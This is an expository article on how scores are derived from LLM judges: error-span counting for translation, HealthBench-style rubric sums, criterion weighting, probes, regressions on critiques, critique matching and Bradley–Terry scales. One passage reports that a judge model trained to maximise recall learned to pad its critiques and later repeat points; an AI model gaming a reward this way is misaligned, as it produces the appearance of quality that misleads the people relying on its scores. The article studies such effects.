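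The prompt also changes how many errors a judge reports. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-as-Experts*, found that listing more error types in the prompt made a judge find more of the real errors but also report more false ones. Two judges with different lists can therefore give the same translation different penalties.

A judge can miss error spans and still rank translations correctly. Popov and colleagues had each judge choose the better of two translations by comparing their penalties. An expert agreed with the other experts' rankings 75.3% of the time, compared with 67.0% for GPT-5.4 and 69.3% for the three models combined. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 74.7% with the same prompt, even though GPT-5.4 was slightly better at finding error spans.

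Averaging over many sentences helps further. Zhan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on three language pairs. It scored 83.4% for ranking whole translation systems but only 54.1% on individual segments. Two weak models scored 51.5% on segments in every set-up, probably because they called every pair a tie. Changing the penalty weights altered DeepSeek-R1's overall agreement with humans by only 0.23 points on average, so the lists of errors seem to have limited its accuracy more than the weights did.

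### Points for rubric criteria

Error lists only deduct points. A rubric can also reward things that an answer should contain. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, is the best-known example. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A judge, usually GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is:

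score = points of all the criteria the answer meets / sum of the positive points

In an example from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose joint keeps bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The assistant recommends fluids and clotting factor but never tells the clinician to call for emergency help.

| Criterion | Points available | Does the answer meet it? | Points earned |
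|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | no | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call for emergency help | −10 | yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluids | +7 | yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | no | 0 |

The answer earns −3 of 25 points, a score of −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues would raise this to 0, because they limit every answer's score to between 0 and 1. But *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official rule as averaging the raw scores first and limiting only the average. If another answer scored 0.60, the official average would be 0.24. Limiting each score first would give 0.30 and hide how harmful the worst answers are.

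### Comparing scores across prompts

Negative points make scores hard to compare across prompts because they lower the score without adding to the denominator. Some researchers therefore turn each negative criterion into a positive one, so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this adds the size of every penalty to the denominator and raises the scores. The haemophilia answer would then earn 7 of 35 points, or 0.20.

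On a single prompt, this never changes which of two answers scores higher, but it can change which system has the higher average. Suppose system Y gives the answer above. System X mentions fluids and also tells the clinician to call for help at the start, and it earns 17 of 25 points. On a second prompt, whose rubric has no negative criteria, X scores 0.20 and Y scores 0.90.

| | System X | System Y |
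|---|---|---|
| First prompt, usual formula | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| First prompt, penalties turned into rewards | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Second prompt, either formula | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Average, usual formula | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Average, penalties turned into rewards | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The verdicts are the same in both cases, but the second formula shrinks X's lead on the first prompt from 0.80 to 0.57, which puts Y ahead overall. This is Lyu and Thompson's point about rescaling each task separately, and here the rescaling comes from how a criterion is worded. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, adjusts each score by the lowest score possible on that prompt, partly so that rewording "has a problem" as "avoids the problem" affects the score less.

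Another option is to standardise the rubrics. *NPCBench* (2026), a cancer-care benchmark, gives every question exactly 10 positive points, deducts 2 for each major error and 1 for each minor one, and stops at zero. A point is then the same share of the maximum score on every question, though some questions may still be harder than others. HealthBench gives every conversation equal weight however long its rubric is, so one criterion can count for far more than another with the same points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and those rubrics ranged from 2 to 48 criteria.

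Long answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, therefore also gives length-adjusted scores:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

For HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset, c is 0.0000784, so every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 7.84 points out of 100. KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters, and the adjustment lowers its score from about 42 to 25. GPT-5.6-sol's answers average about 1,700 characters, and its score rises from about 39 to 41. This reverses the two models' ranking. The adjustment deducts as much for 1,000 characters of useful advice as for 1,000 characters of padding.

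### Deciding whether an answer meets a criterion

All these formulas assume that the judge's verdicts are right. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that, in HealthBench's validation, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample and got an average F1 of 0.707 for "met" and "not met" verdicts, almost the same as the original 0.709. So the judge is about as reliable as a typical physician, but physicians disagree with each other fairly often.

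Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to get a verdict from the same model. In the first, the model writes "yes" or "no". The second uses the model's probability of "yes", rescaled so that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to 1. The third uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations after it has processed the question, answer and criterion. The researchers trained the probe on verdicts from GPT-4o and left the model unchanged.

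These are the average F1 scores on criteria for science questions:

| Judge | Written verdict | Yes-or-no probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The small model's activations evidently contain much more information about the criteria than its written verdicts do. But the comparison favours the probe, because GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the reference verdicts. When the researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPT-4o's verdicts, its written verdicts reached 0.71, so training explains much but not all of the gap. The probe's score also dropped to 0.74 on answers from other models. On a second dataset with more uniform rubrics, the three methods scored nearly the same for the larger model, at 0.89 to 0.91. A probe therefore seems most useful for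 small judges, but it requires access to the model's weights.

The judge's probabilities can replace yes-or-no verdicts in the sum, so that a 75% chance of meeting a 10-point criterion earns 7.5 points. This keeps some of the judge's uncertainty, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies two problems. Judges' probabilities are often so close to 0 or 1 that the result barely differs from counting verdicts. When they are less extreme, criteria with equal weights can have unequal effects on the total. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much as the second.

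### When quality isn't a sum

A weighted sum assumes that the list includes everything that matters, that no merit is counted twice, and that each item's value doesn't depend on the others. The scores depend on what the list includes and how it weights each item. Suppose a rubric for the two answers about aircraft armour gives 5 points for the right conclusion, 3 for the reason, 2 for naming survivorship bias and 1 for another example, and deducts 2 for a factual error. The short answer A scores 8/11 = 0.73, and the long answer B, which contains a wrong date, scores 9/11 = 0.82. If the deduction were 4 points, B would score 7/11 = 0.64 and lose to A. The judge also criticised B's length, but this doesn't affect the score because no criterion covers length.

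Explicit weights at least make trade-offs between criteria visible. Without them, the judge has to make those trade-offs itself. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six open-weight judges, without reasoning, on pairs where each answer met a criterion that the other failed. The rules allowed a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The judges still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such pairs, depending on the model.

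When all criteria have equal weight, a wrong answer can outscore a right one. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a wrong answer about the capital of France that beats the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Their method has a language model pick the more important criterion in each pair, then converts these choices into weights with a standard matrix calculation. They report that, on six benchmarks, the resulting scores agreed with human preferences better than equally weighted scores did. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found little benefit from changing how criteria were weighted or grouped, but its baseline already rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. Together, these results suggest that rough weights are worth having, but that refining them matters less than improving the criteria.

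*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends removing overlapping criteria because they distort the total. Yang and colleagues give an example in which an answer wins by making one recommendation that satisfies three similar criteria. But some overlap is useful. In the haemophilia rubric, two criteria about calling for help together form a three-level scale for the most urgent advice. An answer that mentions fluids scores −0.12 if it never says to call, 0.28 if it says so late and 0.68 if it says so at the start.

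A sum also lets strengths make up for a fatal fault. Some benchmarks avoid this by requiring a model to meet several criteria at once. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), PhysicianBench passes a case only if the model passes every checkpoint. But a model that fails one checkpoint then gets the same result as one that fails them all.

A list of errors can also miss qualities of the whole text. MQM gives every error-free translation the same score, even if one reads beautifully and another is dull. Almaghout and colleagues found a more serious case among translations into Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of which were in Modern Standard Arabic. The instructions required a score of zero for the wrong variety, and the human annotators followed them, but the LLM judges gave high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. A rubric can include a criterion for overall effect, but the judge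 then has to make the kind of general judgement the rubric was meant to replace.

### Learning how to combine the answers

An analyst can learn from human ratings how to combine the parts, instead of choosing weights. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) have a model answer nine questions about a conversation with a technical-support assistant. Eight cover specific qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth asks about overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. A small neural network takes the model's probabilities for every possible answer and predicts how a particular human annotator would rate satisfaction. Some of the network's parameters are shared across annotators and others are specific to each one, so it can learn what each person prioritizes and how severely they rate. It can also learn that one quality matters only when another is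 present, which a weighted sum can't represent.

On 741 human ratings of simulated conversations, the predictions had a typical error of 0.40 points and a correlation of 0.40 with the ratings. The model's own satisfaction ratings had an error of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.18. Their error was larger than the 0.82 from always predicting the average. The reported error of 0.40 looks too low, because if the error and correlation cover the same ratings, a correlation of 0.40 can't give an error below 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.75. The increase in correlation from 0.18 to 0.40 is more plausible.

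On conversations with real users, the correlation was 0.35, and it fell to 0.08 without the question about whether the assistant cited sources. Removing the question about redundancy barely changed it. When the network also received the annotator's own answers to the eight specific questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. This suggests that the questions covered much of what annotators cared about and that the main weakness was the model's answers to them. The model was GPT-3.5, so a current judge would probably do better.

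*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds more controls in a method called Rulers. A language model first turns a human rubric into a checklist, which stays fixed for every text. For each item, the judge gives 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text, which a program checks. If five items about organisation get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the total is 6 of a possible 10. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, which rounds to 3. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples then combines these scores, along with their squares and products, and a final step matches the results to the distribution of human scores.

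With GPT-4o-mini judging student essays, Rulers reached a weighted kappa of 0.71 with human scores, compared with 0.46 when the judge gave one overall score. Fitting those overall scores to the human scale in the same way raised the kappa to 0.54, so about a third of the gain came from the fitting alone. On summaries, Rulers led a simpler checklist method with the same fitting by only 0.01, well within the margin of error. Removing the fixed checklist, the evidence or the final matching step lowered the essay result by 0.02 to 0.05, also within the margin of error, so it isn't clear how much each step contributes.

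### Auditing the parts

The best argument for adding up errors or criteria is that people can check each one. A clinician can easily check whether an answer says to call for help, but can't verify a score of 4 out of 5 in the same way. Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about more subjective criteria, such as completeness and clarity.

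Stored verdicts also let an analyst change the formula without running the judge again, which a single overall rating would not allow. *Does the Citation Matter?* did this to test how much its results depended on the criteria about advice to seek medical care. It removed those criteria from both the points earned and the points available, then recalculated the scores.

Quoted evidence makes a verdict faster to check, but a program can confirm only that the quotation appears in the text. A person still has to decide whether it supports the verdict. Even so, the program's check is useful. When Almaghout and colleagues asked judges to report where each error began and ended, at least 80% of the reported positions didn't match the words the judges had quoted. The researchers found the correct positions by searching for the quoted words.

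Judges can still disagree about a single criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges' verdicts on 931 criteria for reports from each of three research assistants. The judges agreed on 75% to 83% of the verdicts, depending on the assistant. Agreement was lowest for the assistant with the best reports, with a kappa of 0.40 overall and 0.31 on the most important criteria.

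## Scoring and comparing whole critiques

In a free-form critique, a judge can raise problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but two critiques of the same answer may have no points in common. An analyst can still get numbers from critiques by predicting human ratings from the text, comparing each critique with one that a person wrote, or deriving criteria from a large set of comments and rating each comment on them.

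### Predicting human ratings from a critique

Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, leave the judge unchanged and train a small regression on its output. The judge writes a critique and a rating, and a language model turns the critique into an embedding, here a list of 4,096 numbers. The regression then predicts the rating a person would give:

predicted rating = w · embedding + v × judge's rating + c

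Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, and w · embedding means multiplying each number in the embedding by its weight and adding the results. The weight v sets how much the judge's rating counts, and c is a constant. If every weight in w is 0, v is 1 and c is 0, the formula returns the judge's rating. With enough training data, the regression should therefore predict at least as well as the judge. Training minimises the squared error on a sample of human ratings, plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because there are far more weights than examples.

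The researchers tested this on summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7, using 859 of the ratings for training. With Prometheus-2-7B as the judge, mean squared error fell from 6.35 to 2.63, but rank correlation with the human ratings also fell, from 0.315 to 0.292. With Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 4.70 to 2.70 and the correlation from 0.212 to 0.176.

The error fell so far without any improvement in the ordering because much of it came from the judge's scale. Prometheus's ratings averaged 3.4, while the human ratings averaged 5.0. Prometheus never gave a 5 or a 6, but people gave those ratings to 38% of the summaries. As with the strict judge of the legal summaries, correcting the scale doesn't improve the order. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) reports the same pattern across 17 ways of calibrating judges: the median rank correlation was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

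The regression is therefore useful for estimating a system's average human rating, but it is less useful for ranking and can be misleading for pass rates. About two thirds of its predictions for the summaries round to 5 and none round to 7, although 7 was the most common human rating. With a pass mark of 7, every summary would fail. The predictions bunch together because guessing near the average keeps squared error low when the inputs contain little information about the rating. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger judge with no regression, ranked the summaries much better, with a rank correlation of 0.476, but its squared error was 5.14, so anyone choosing a judge by squared error alone would have rejected it.

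### What the critique adds to the rating

Sahoo and colleagues don't report a regression on the judge's rating alone, so their main comparison can't show whether the critique helped, but their published counts of human and judge ratings allow a rough check. The first and last rows below are their results for Prometheus, and the two middle rows follow from the counts and correlations. HelpSteer2 is a set of answers that people rated for helpfulness on a five-point scale.

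| Prediction | Squared error, summaries | Rank correlation, summaries | Squared error, HelpSteer2 | Rank correlation, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own rating | 6.35 | 0.315 | 2.23 | 0.152 |
| Average human rating for every output | 2.87 | none | 1.56 | none |
| Best straight line on the judge's rating | 2.58 | 0.315 | 1.50 | 0.152 |
| Regression on critique and rating | 2.63 | 0.292 | 1.43 | 0.244 |

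On the summaries, predicting the average human rating for every output removes most of the error. Adjusting the judge's rating with a straight line (roughly 3.9 + 0.32 × rating) does slightly better than the full regression. The line has a small advantage because it is fitted to the test ratings, but this hardly matters with only two numbers to fit and over 6,000 ratings. The critiques seem to have added nothing on this dataset.

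On HelpSteer2, the critiques did improve the ranking. Rank correlation rose from 0.152 to 0.244, and this gain must come from the critiques because a linear rescaling of the judge's ratings can't improve their order. Llama's rank correlation also rose, from 0.186 to 0.243. Error fell only slightly, with the regression's 1.43 about 4% below what the judge's rating could achieve alone.

The paper's closest test to an ablation removed parts of each embedding at random. Removing seven eighths of the numbers raised the error on summaries from 2.60 to 3.53. Ignoring both the critique and the rating gave a lower error, 2.87, so the increase may reflect a poorly fitted regression more than lost information. Replacing the judge's embeddings with those of a small general-purpose model made little difference to the predicted ratings.

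The journal version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. In its abstract, it claims consistent gains over the original judges only on the metrics that the regressions optimise.

*Position: Peer Review Should Be Calibrated via LLM Scoring* (2026) proposes using a language model to convert the strengths and weaknesses in each conference review into a score on a common scale. A large difference between this score and the reviewer's own would prompt a closer look, such as a request for more justification. A low score with mild comments may mean that the reviewer is severe, or that the comments leave out the real objection.

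### Predicting a preference from two critiques

Sahoo and colleagues also combine separate critiques of two answers to predict which answer people prefer. Their formula is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. It simplifies to:

P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(w · (embedding 1 − embedding 2) + v × log(rating 1 / rating 2) + c)

The two answers about aircraft armour both received a 4, so the middle term is log(4/4) = 0 and the prediction depends on the critiques. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for praise of the explanation and one for reported faults. The critique of A gives (0.3, 0.1) and the critique of B gives (0.8, 0.6). If the weights are 2 and −3 and c is 0, the total is 2 × (0.3 − 0.8) − 3 × (0.1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Since sigmoid(0.5) ≈ 0.62, A has a predicted 62% chance of being preferred. Real embeddings have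 thousands of numbers without such clear meanings, so it is hard to see which parts of a critique affected the prediction most.

The middle term depends on the ratio between ratings, which is questionable because a 2 against a 1 then counts about three times as much as a 5 against a 4.

The method worked well on Offset Bias, a dataset that pairs good answers with fluent ones containing planted errors. Comparing Llama's ratings identified the good answer in 61.5% of pairs, and the method raised this to 80.0% after training on 680 pairs. For Prometheus, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 78.3%. Rescaling the ratings couldn't have produced gains this large, so the critiques must have contained information that the ratings lacked. But the method may have partly learned what critiques of deliberately damaged answers look like.

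The gains didn't carry over to Nectar, where GPT-4 supplied the preferences. With Llama, the formula reached 63.5%, while simply having Llama compare the two answers reached 71.0%. With Prometheus, the two methods scored about the same.

### Matching a critique against a human one

A regression needs only human ratings, but if people have also written critiques, an analyst can check whether the judge noticed the same things. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract the main points, but not minor complaints, from a human critique and a judge's critique of the same pair of answers. They then compute precision, recall and F1 on the points, as translation researchers do with error spans.

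Suppose a person and a judge both prefer answer A in the aircraft example:

| Point | Person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| B gets a date wrong | yes | yes |
| B is too long | yes | yes |
| A answers the question directly | yes | no |
| A doesn't name the principle | no | yes |
| B applies the principle to another case | no | yes |

The judge makes four points, two of which match the person's three. Precision is 2/4 = 0.50, recall is 2/3 ≈ 0.67 and F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) ≈ 0.57. Wang, Wang and colleagues count a critique as sound when training judges if its F1 is above 0.5, so this one passes. If the judge made one more point that the person didn't mention, F1 would drop to 2 × 2 / (5 + 3) = 0.50 and the critique would fail, even if the extra point was true and important. The method therefore measures agreement with one person's list of points, which is narrower than the quality of a critique.

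Using recall alone would avoid penalising extra points, but it encourages padding. When the researchers trained a judge to maximise recall, it learned to write too many points, and its accuracy on benchmarks fell. F1 was harder to exploit, but in long training runs the judge began to repeat the same point. The researchers then told the matching model to check for repetition first.

They validated the method on only 49 critiques, which they had labelled correct or incorrect by hand. With Gemini 2.5 Pro extracting and matching the main points, F1 gave the right label for 45 of them (92%). Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. With GPT-5-mini, which they used for training because it was cheaper, F1 gave the right label for 42.

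Asking a model directly whether a critique was correct worked much worse. Gemini got 36 of 49 right, GPT-5-mini 24 and GPT-4o-mini 13. GPT-4o-mini's score is well below chance, which could happen if it judged nearly every critique correct in a sample where most were wrong. Having a human critique to compare against clearly helped, at least on this small sample.

### Right preferences with flawed critiques

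Wang, Wang and colleagues used the matching method to check how often a judge picks the right answer for the wrong reasons. In one of their examples, both the human and the judge prefer the first of two explanations of the French Revolution. The human objects to historical errors in the second, but the judge describes both as factually correct and prefers the first for its structure.

Such cases were common on HelpSteer3, a dataset of answer pairs with human preferences and critiques. The share of flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small model trained for judging. These appear to be shares of the judgements with the right preference, rather than of all judgements, because the paper later describes the same quantity as the probability of a flawed critique given a correct outcome. Its introduction gives a range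 of 20–30% of correct preferences, which only the Gemini figure fits. The models date from 2025, so newer judges may do better.

If Gemini's 26% applies to its results on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, where it chose the preferred answer 82% of the time, only about 61% of its judgements had both the right preference and a sound critique. A pairwise judge can easily be right by luck, since random guessing would be right half the time. Correct answers to maths problems are much harder to guess, and in the researchers' comparison they rarely came with invalid reasoning.

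Some of these flawed critiques may be reasonable ones that emphasised different points from the human's. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a test that doesn't need a human critique. A language model is given the correct preference and checks whether the judge's critique offers a specific, substantive reason for it. Generic praise and comments on surface properties such as conciseness fail. A critique whose only point was that B is too long would therefore fail, although that point counts in the judge's favour in the matching example. The share of critiques counted as flawed thus depends heavily on how "flawed" is defined.

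Matching seems to pick up something useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with a reward for correct preferences and a bonus for sound critiques. On all seven benchmarks, it chose more accurately than a judge trained without the bonus. The paper reports average accuracies of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven results with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is about 2 points rather than 3.

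Human critiques are expensive, so most of the training pairs didn't have one. For those pairs, the researchers trained a second model to predict the reward from the judge's critique. This model became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed during training, unless the researchers kept updating it. A model that scores critiques may therefore need new human examples whenever the judge changes.

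### Deriving criteria from comments

Matching produces one number per critique and needs a human critique of the same answer. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) instead derives criteria from a whole body of comments and scores every comment on each criterion. The comments are 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during robot-assisted operations, but the same procedure could work on critiques from an LLM judge.

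The procedure has four steps:

1. Five separate GPT-4o sessions each read 50 randomly chosen comments and propose criteria, with descriptions of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5.
2. GPT-4o rates all the comments on every proposed criterion.
3. A clustering program groups criteria whose ratings rise and fall together. This produced six groups.
4. GPT-4o writes one definition for each group and rates every comment from 1 to 5 on the final six criteria.

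The six criteria were encouragement, urgency, actionability, timeliness, clarity and reflection. "Open the jaws, and sweep down" scores high on actionability, and "so what does that tell you?" scores high on reflection. Because the criteria come from the comments, nobody has to guess beforehand what the comments will contain. But the list depends on the sample, so a concern that rarely appears in the comments may never become a criterion.

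Two people with surgical knowledge rated 30 comments on the same criteria. The weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the average human rating ranged from 0.54 for timeliness to 0.79 for actionability. Agreement between the two raters was similar, at 0.44 to 0.79. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 30 comments, and the confidence interval for encouragement runs from 0.42 to 0.86.

A better test is whether the ratings predict what trainees did next, which human annotators had recorded separately. Given one comment that led a trainee to change their behaviour and one that didn't, a model using only the six ratings gives the first a higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using categories that human experts had defined and assigned by hand reached 70%, and one using both the ratings and the categories reached 78%. The comparison isn't entirely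 fair, because the researchers tested the criteria on the same comments they came from, though GPT-4o never saw the trainees' responses. All the comments also come from one dataset, so the criteria may not suit other hospitals.

Scores from Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-Next predicted changes in behaviour almost as well as GPT-4o's did, but the individual ratings often differed. Average kappas with GPT-4o were only 0.53 and 0.60, although about 90% of ratings were within one point of GPT-4o's. Scores from two models on the same derived criteria are therefore not interchangeable, even when both sets are useful.

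### The argument over a single number

Reducing a critique to one number discards most of its content. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques, one of a correct but redundant response and one of a compact response with many typos. Both critiques might reduce to a score of 0.8, although the responses need different corrections.

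The surgical data contain an example of this loss. Each extra point on reflection was associated with a 28% lower rate of trainees changing what they were doing, but a 34% higher rate of spoken acknowledgement. These associations may not be causal, because questions that invite reflection may come at moments when nothing needs correcting. Still, a single score for feedback quality would have to treat reflection as either good or bad, which would hide one of the two associations.

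Luo and colleagues avoid the reduction by training a model on the critiques themselves. The model learns to produce a response from the prompt and the critique that the response received. At test time, it is given the prompt with a favourable critique and writes a response to fit. After further training on its own responses and new critiques of them, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.7% on five maths benchmarks, up from 27.0%. GRPO, a standard method that learns from numerical scores, reached 38.4% with scores from GPT-5-nano, which also wrote the critiques.

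Training on critiques worked about as well as training on scores, with no clear gain in accuracy from the extra detail. It did give more control over the responses, because a critique can mention a specific feature and a single score cannot. When the critique in the prompt mentioned superfluous code, 74% of the responses contained code, compared with 23% when the critique was purely favourable.

This experiment also relied on numbers more than its title suggests. GPT-5-nano's scores determined which critiques counted as favourable, and the researchers selected one correct and one incorrect response for each training prompt. Maths also favours numerical scores, because correctness captures most of what matters in an answer. The experiment doesn't show which method would do better on essays or advice.

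The main reply to the objection is that many decisions require a ranking. A developer has to choose one model to release, and a leaderboard has to list one system first. Separate scores on several criteria often don't determine which option is best. If six criteria were independent and never tied, one answer would beat the other on all six in only 2 × (1/2)^6 ≈ 3% of pairs. Real criteria overlap, so the share would usually be higher, but most choices would still require a trade-off.

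This reply justifies using a number for a particular decision, but not discarding the critique, because different decisions can require different numbers from the same text. For example, a surgical trainer who wants an immediate correction would weight reflection differently from one who wants a discussion.

The number also has to be accurate enough for the decision it informs. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score five models' one-sentence interpretations of interviews with teachers. People also rated 60 of the interpretations. Across models, the judge's average scores broadly followed the direction of the human ratings but differed substantially in size. On individual excerpts whose meaning wasn't literal, the judge's faithfulness and correctness scores often didn't match the human ratings.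 Han and colleagues conclude that such scores are better for eliminating weak models than for replacing human judgement.

### Using one model to measure another's critique

Most of these methods use a language model to read the critiques, so the model's mistakes can affect the scores. The regression is the least exposed to this problem when its targets are human ratings. Matching starts from a human critique, but a model still decides which points are central and which ones match. Wang, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for those decisions when they measured the share of flawed critiques, and Gemini's own critiques had the lowest share of the three named models. Gemini may have written the best critiques, or it may have matched points more easily when they were in its own phrasing. Repeating the measurement with a different matching model would help separate these explanations.

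The surgical study relied even more on a single model, since GPT-4o proposed, defined and applied the criteria. Two runs of GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly, with kappas from 0.92 to 1.00, but a model can make the same mistake in both runs.

A model that grades critiques can also reward the wrong qualities. *Benchmarking LLMs Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2025) reports that rephrasing or lengthening a peer review can raise the score GPT-4o gives it without making the review more informative. The paper proposes GEM, which estimates how much information one review carries about another review of the same work. GEM's scores were harder to inflate in these ways, but a language model still makes the estimate, so GEM only reduces the reliance on a model's opinion.

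Evidence from outside the models, such as the trainees' recorded behaviour, is more convincing. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran another test of this kind, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers using only a judge's critiques. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems where tests check the code, 87.2% of the revised answers were correct with critiques from the judge trained on human critiques, compared with 82.3% for a judge trained only on preferences. The gap was smaller on maths problems, at 68.4% against 67.0%. Gemini could have fixed some errors without help, but it revised the answers in both conditions, so the difference probably reflects the critiques.

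## Building a scale from pairwise preferences

A judge that compares two outputs returns only a choice, so it leaves no ratings to average. But if a judge compares several systems' answers to many prompts, the wins and losses are enough to place the systems on a scale. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one score:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

Sahoo and colleagues use a formula of the same form to predict a preference from two critiques, but their scores come from the text of the critiques. Here the scores are unknown, and the analyst looks for the values that make the observed wins most likely.

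### From win counts to scores

Suppose a judge compares three systems, X, Y and Z, on 100 prompts per pair. X beats Y 60 times, Y beats Z 70 times and X beats Z 75 times.

The logarithm of the odds turns a probability back into a score gap. The result for X and Y alone puts X ahead by log(60/40) ≈ 0.405, and the result for Y and Z alone puts Y ahead by log(70/30) ≈ 0.847. X should then be about 1.25 above Z and win about 78 of their 100 comparisons, but it won only 75. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, so we choose the scores that make the three results together most likely. At those scores, every system's expected wins equal its actual wins, which are 135 for X, 110 for Y and 55 for Z. With Z's score fixed at 0, Y scores 0.80 and X scores 1.16.

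| Pair | Score gap | Expected wins for the first system | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 0.36 | 59 | 60 |
| Y against Z | 0.80 | 69 | 70 |
| X against Z | 1.16 | 76 | 75 |

Every pair met equally often here, so the scores put the systems in the same order as their total wins. The model is more useful when some pairs meet more often than others. If Y had mostly faced X while X had mostly faced Z, Y's share of wins would understate its quality, but the model would adjust for the stronger opponent. If a system wins every comparison, its most likely score is infinite unless the analyst penalizes extreme scores.

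### Ties, the zero and the unit

The basic model allows only wins and losses, so analysts usually count a tie as half a win for each side. A record of 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties then counts the same as 60 wins, 40 losses and no ties. The ordered logit model can keep ties separate by treating loss, tie and win as three levels, with cutpoints at −c and c. If X scores 0.36 above Y and c = 0.4, X wins 49% of their comparisons, loses 32% and ties 19%.

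Like the latent scale for ratings, this scale has no natural zero, but a gap of 1 always corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. Many leaderboards convert the scores to Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. One Bradley–Terry unit is about 174 Elo points, so X leads Z by about 200 Elo points.

The size of a gap also depends on how consistent the judge is. Suppose a second judge flips a coin on half the prompts and otherwise behaves like the first. X would then beat Z 63% of the time instead of 76%, and the gap would shrink from 1.16 to 0.53 even though the answers are the same.

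Scores from separate leaderboards are therefore not comparable by themselves. A system W that scores 1.50 on another leaderboard may still be worse than X, because that leaderboard's zero may mark a much weaker system. Suppose Z is on both leaderboards and scores 0.90 on the second. W is then 0.60 above Z on the second leaderboard, while X is 1.16 above Z on the first, so X seems better. But one shared system can align only the zeros, not the units. If Y is also on both, and leads Z by 0.80 on the first leaderboard but 0.40 on the second, gaps on the second are half as large. W's lead over Z becomes 1.20 on the first scale, which puts W just ahead of X.

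### Order effects

In the model, only the two scores affect which answer wins, but many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The standard correction is to ask in both orders and average the results, which gives 65%. An analyst can also add a position term h to the score gap when A comes first and subtract it when A comes second. In this example the gap and h are both about 0.69, so A would win 67% of the time if position had no effect.

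Averaging a judge's preferences over both orders of the responses doesn't produce a clear preference if the judge chose mainly by position. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly followed position, so many of its averaged preferences were close to 50%. GPT-4-Turbo usually still had a clear preference after averaging.

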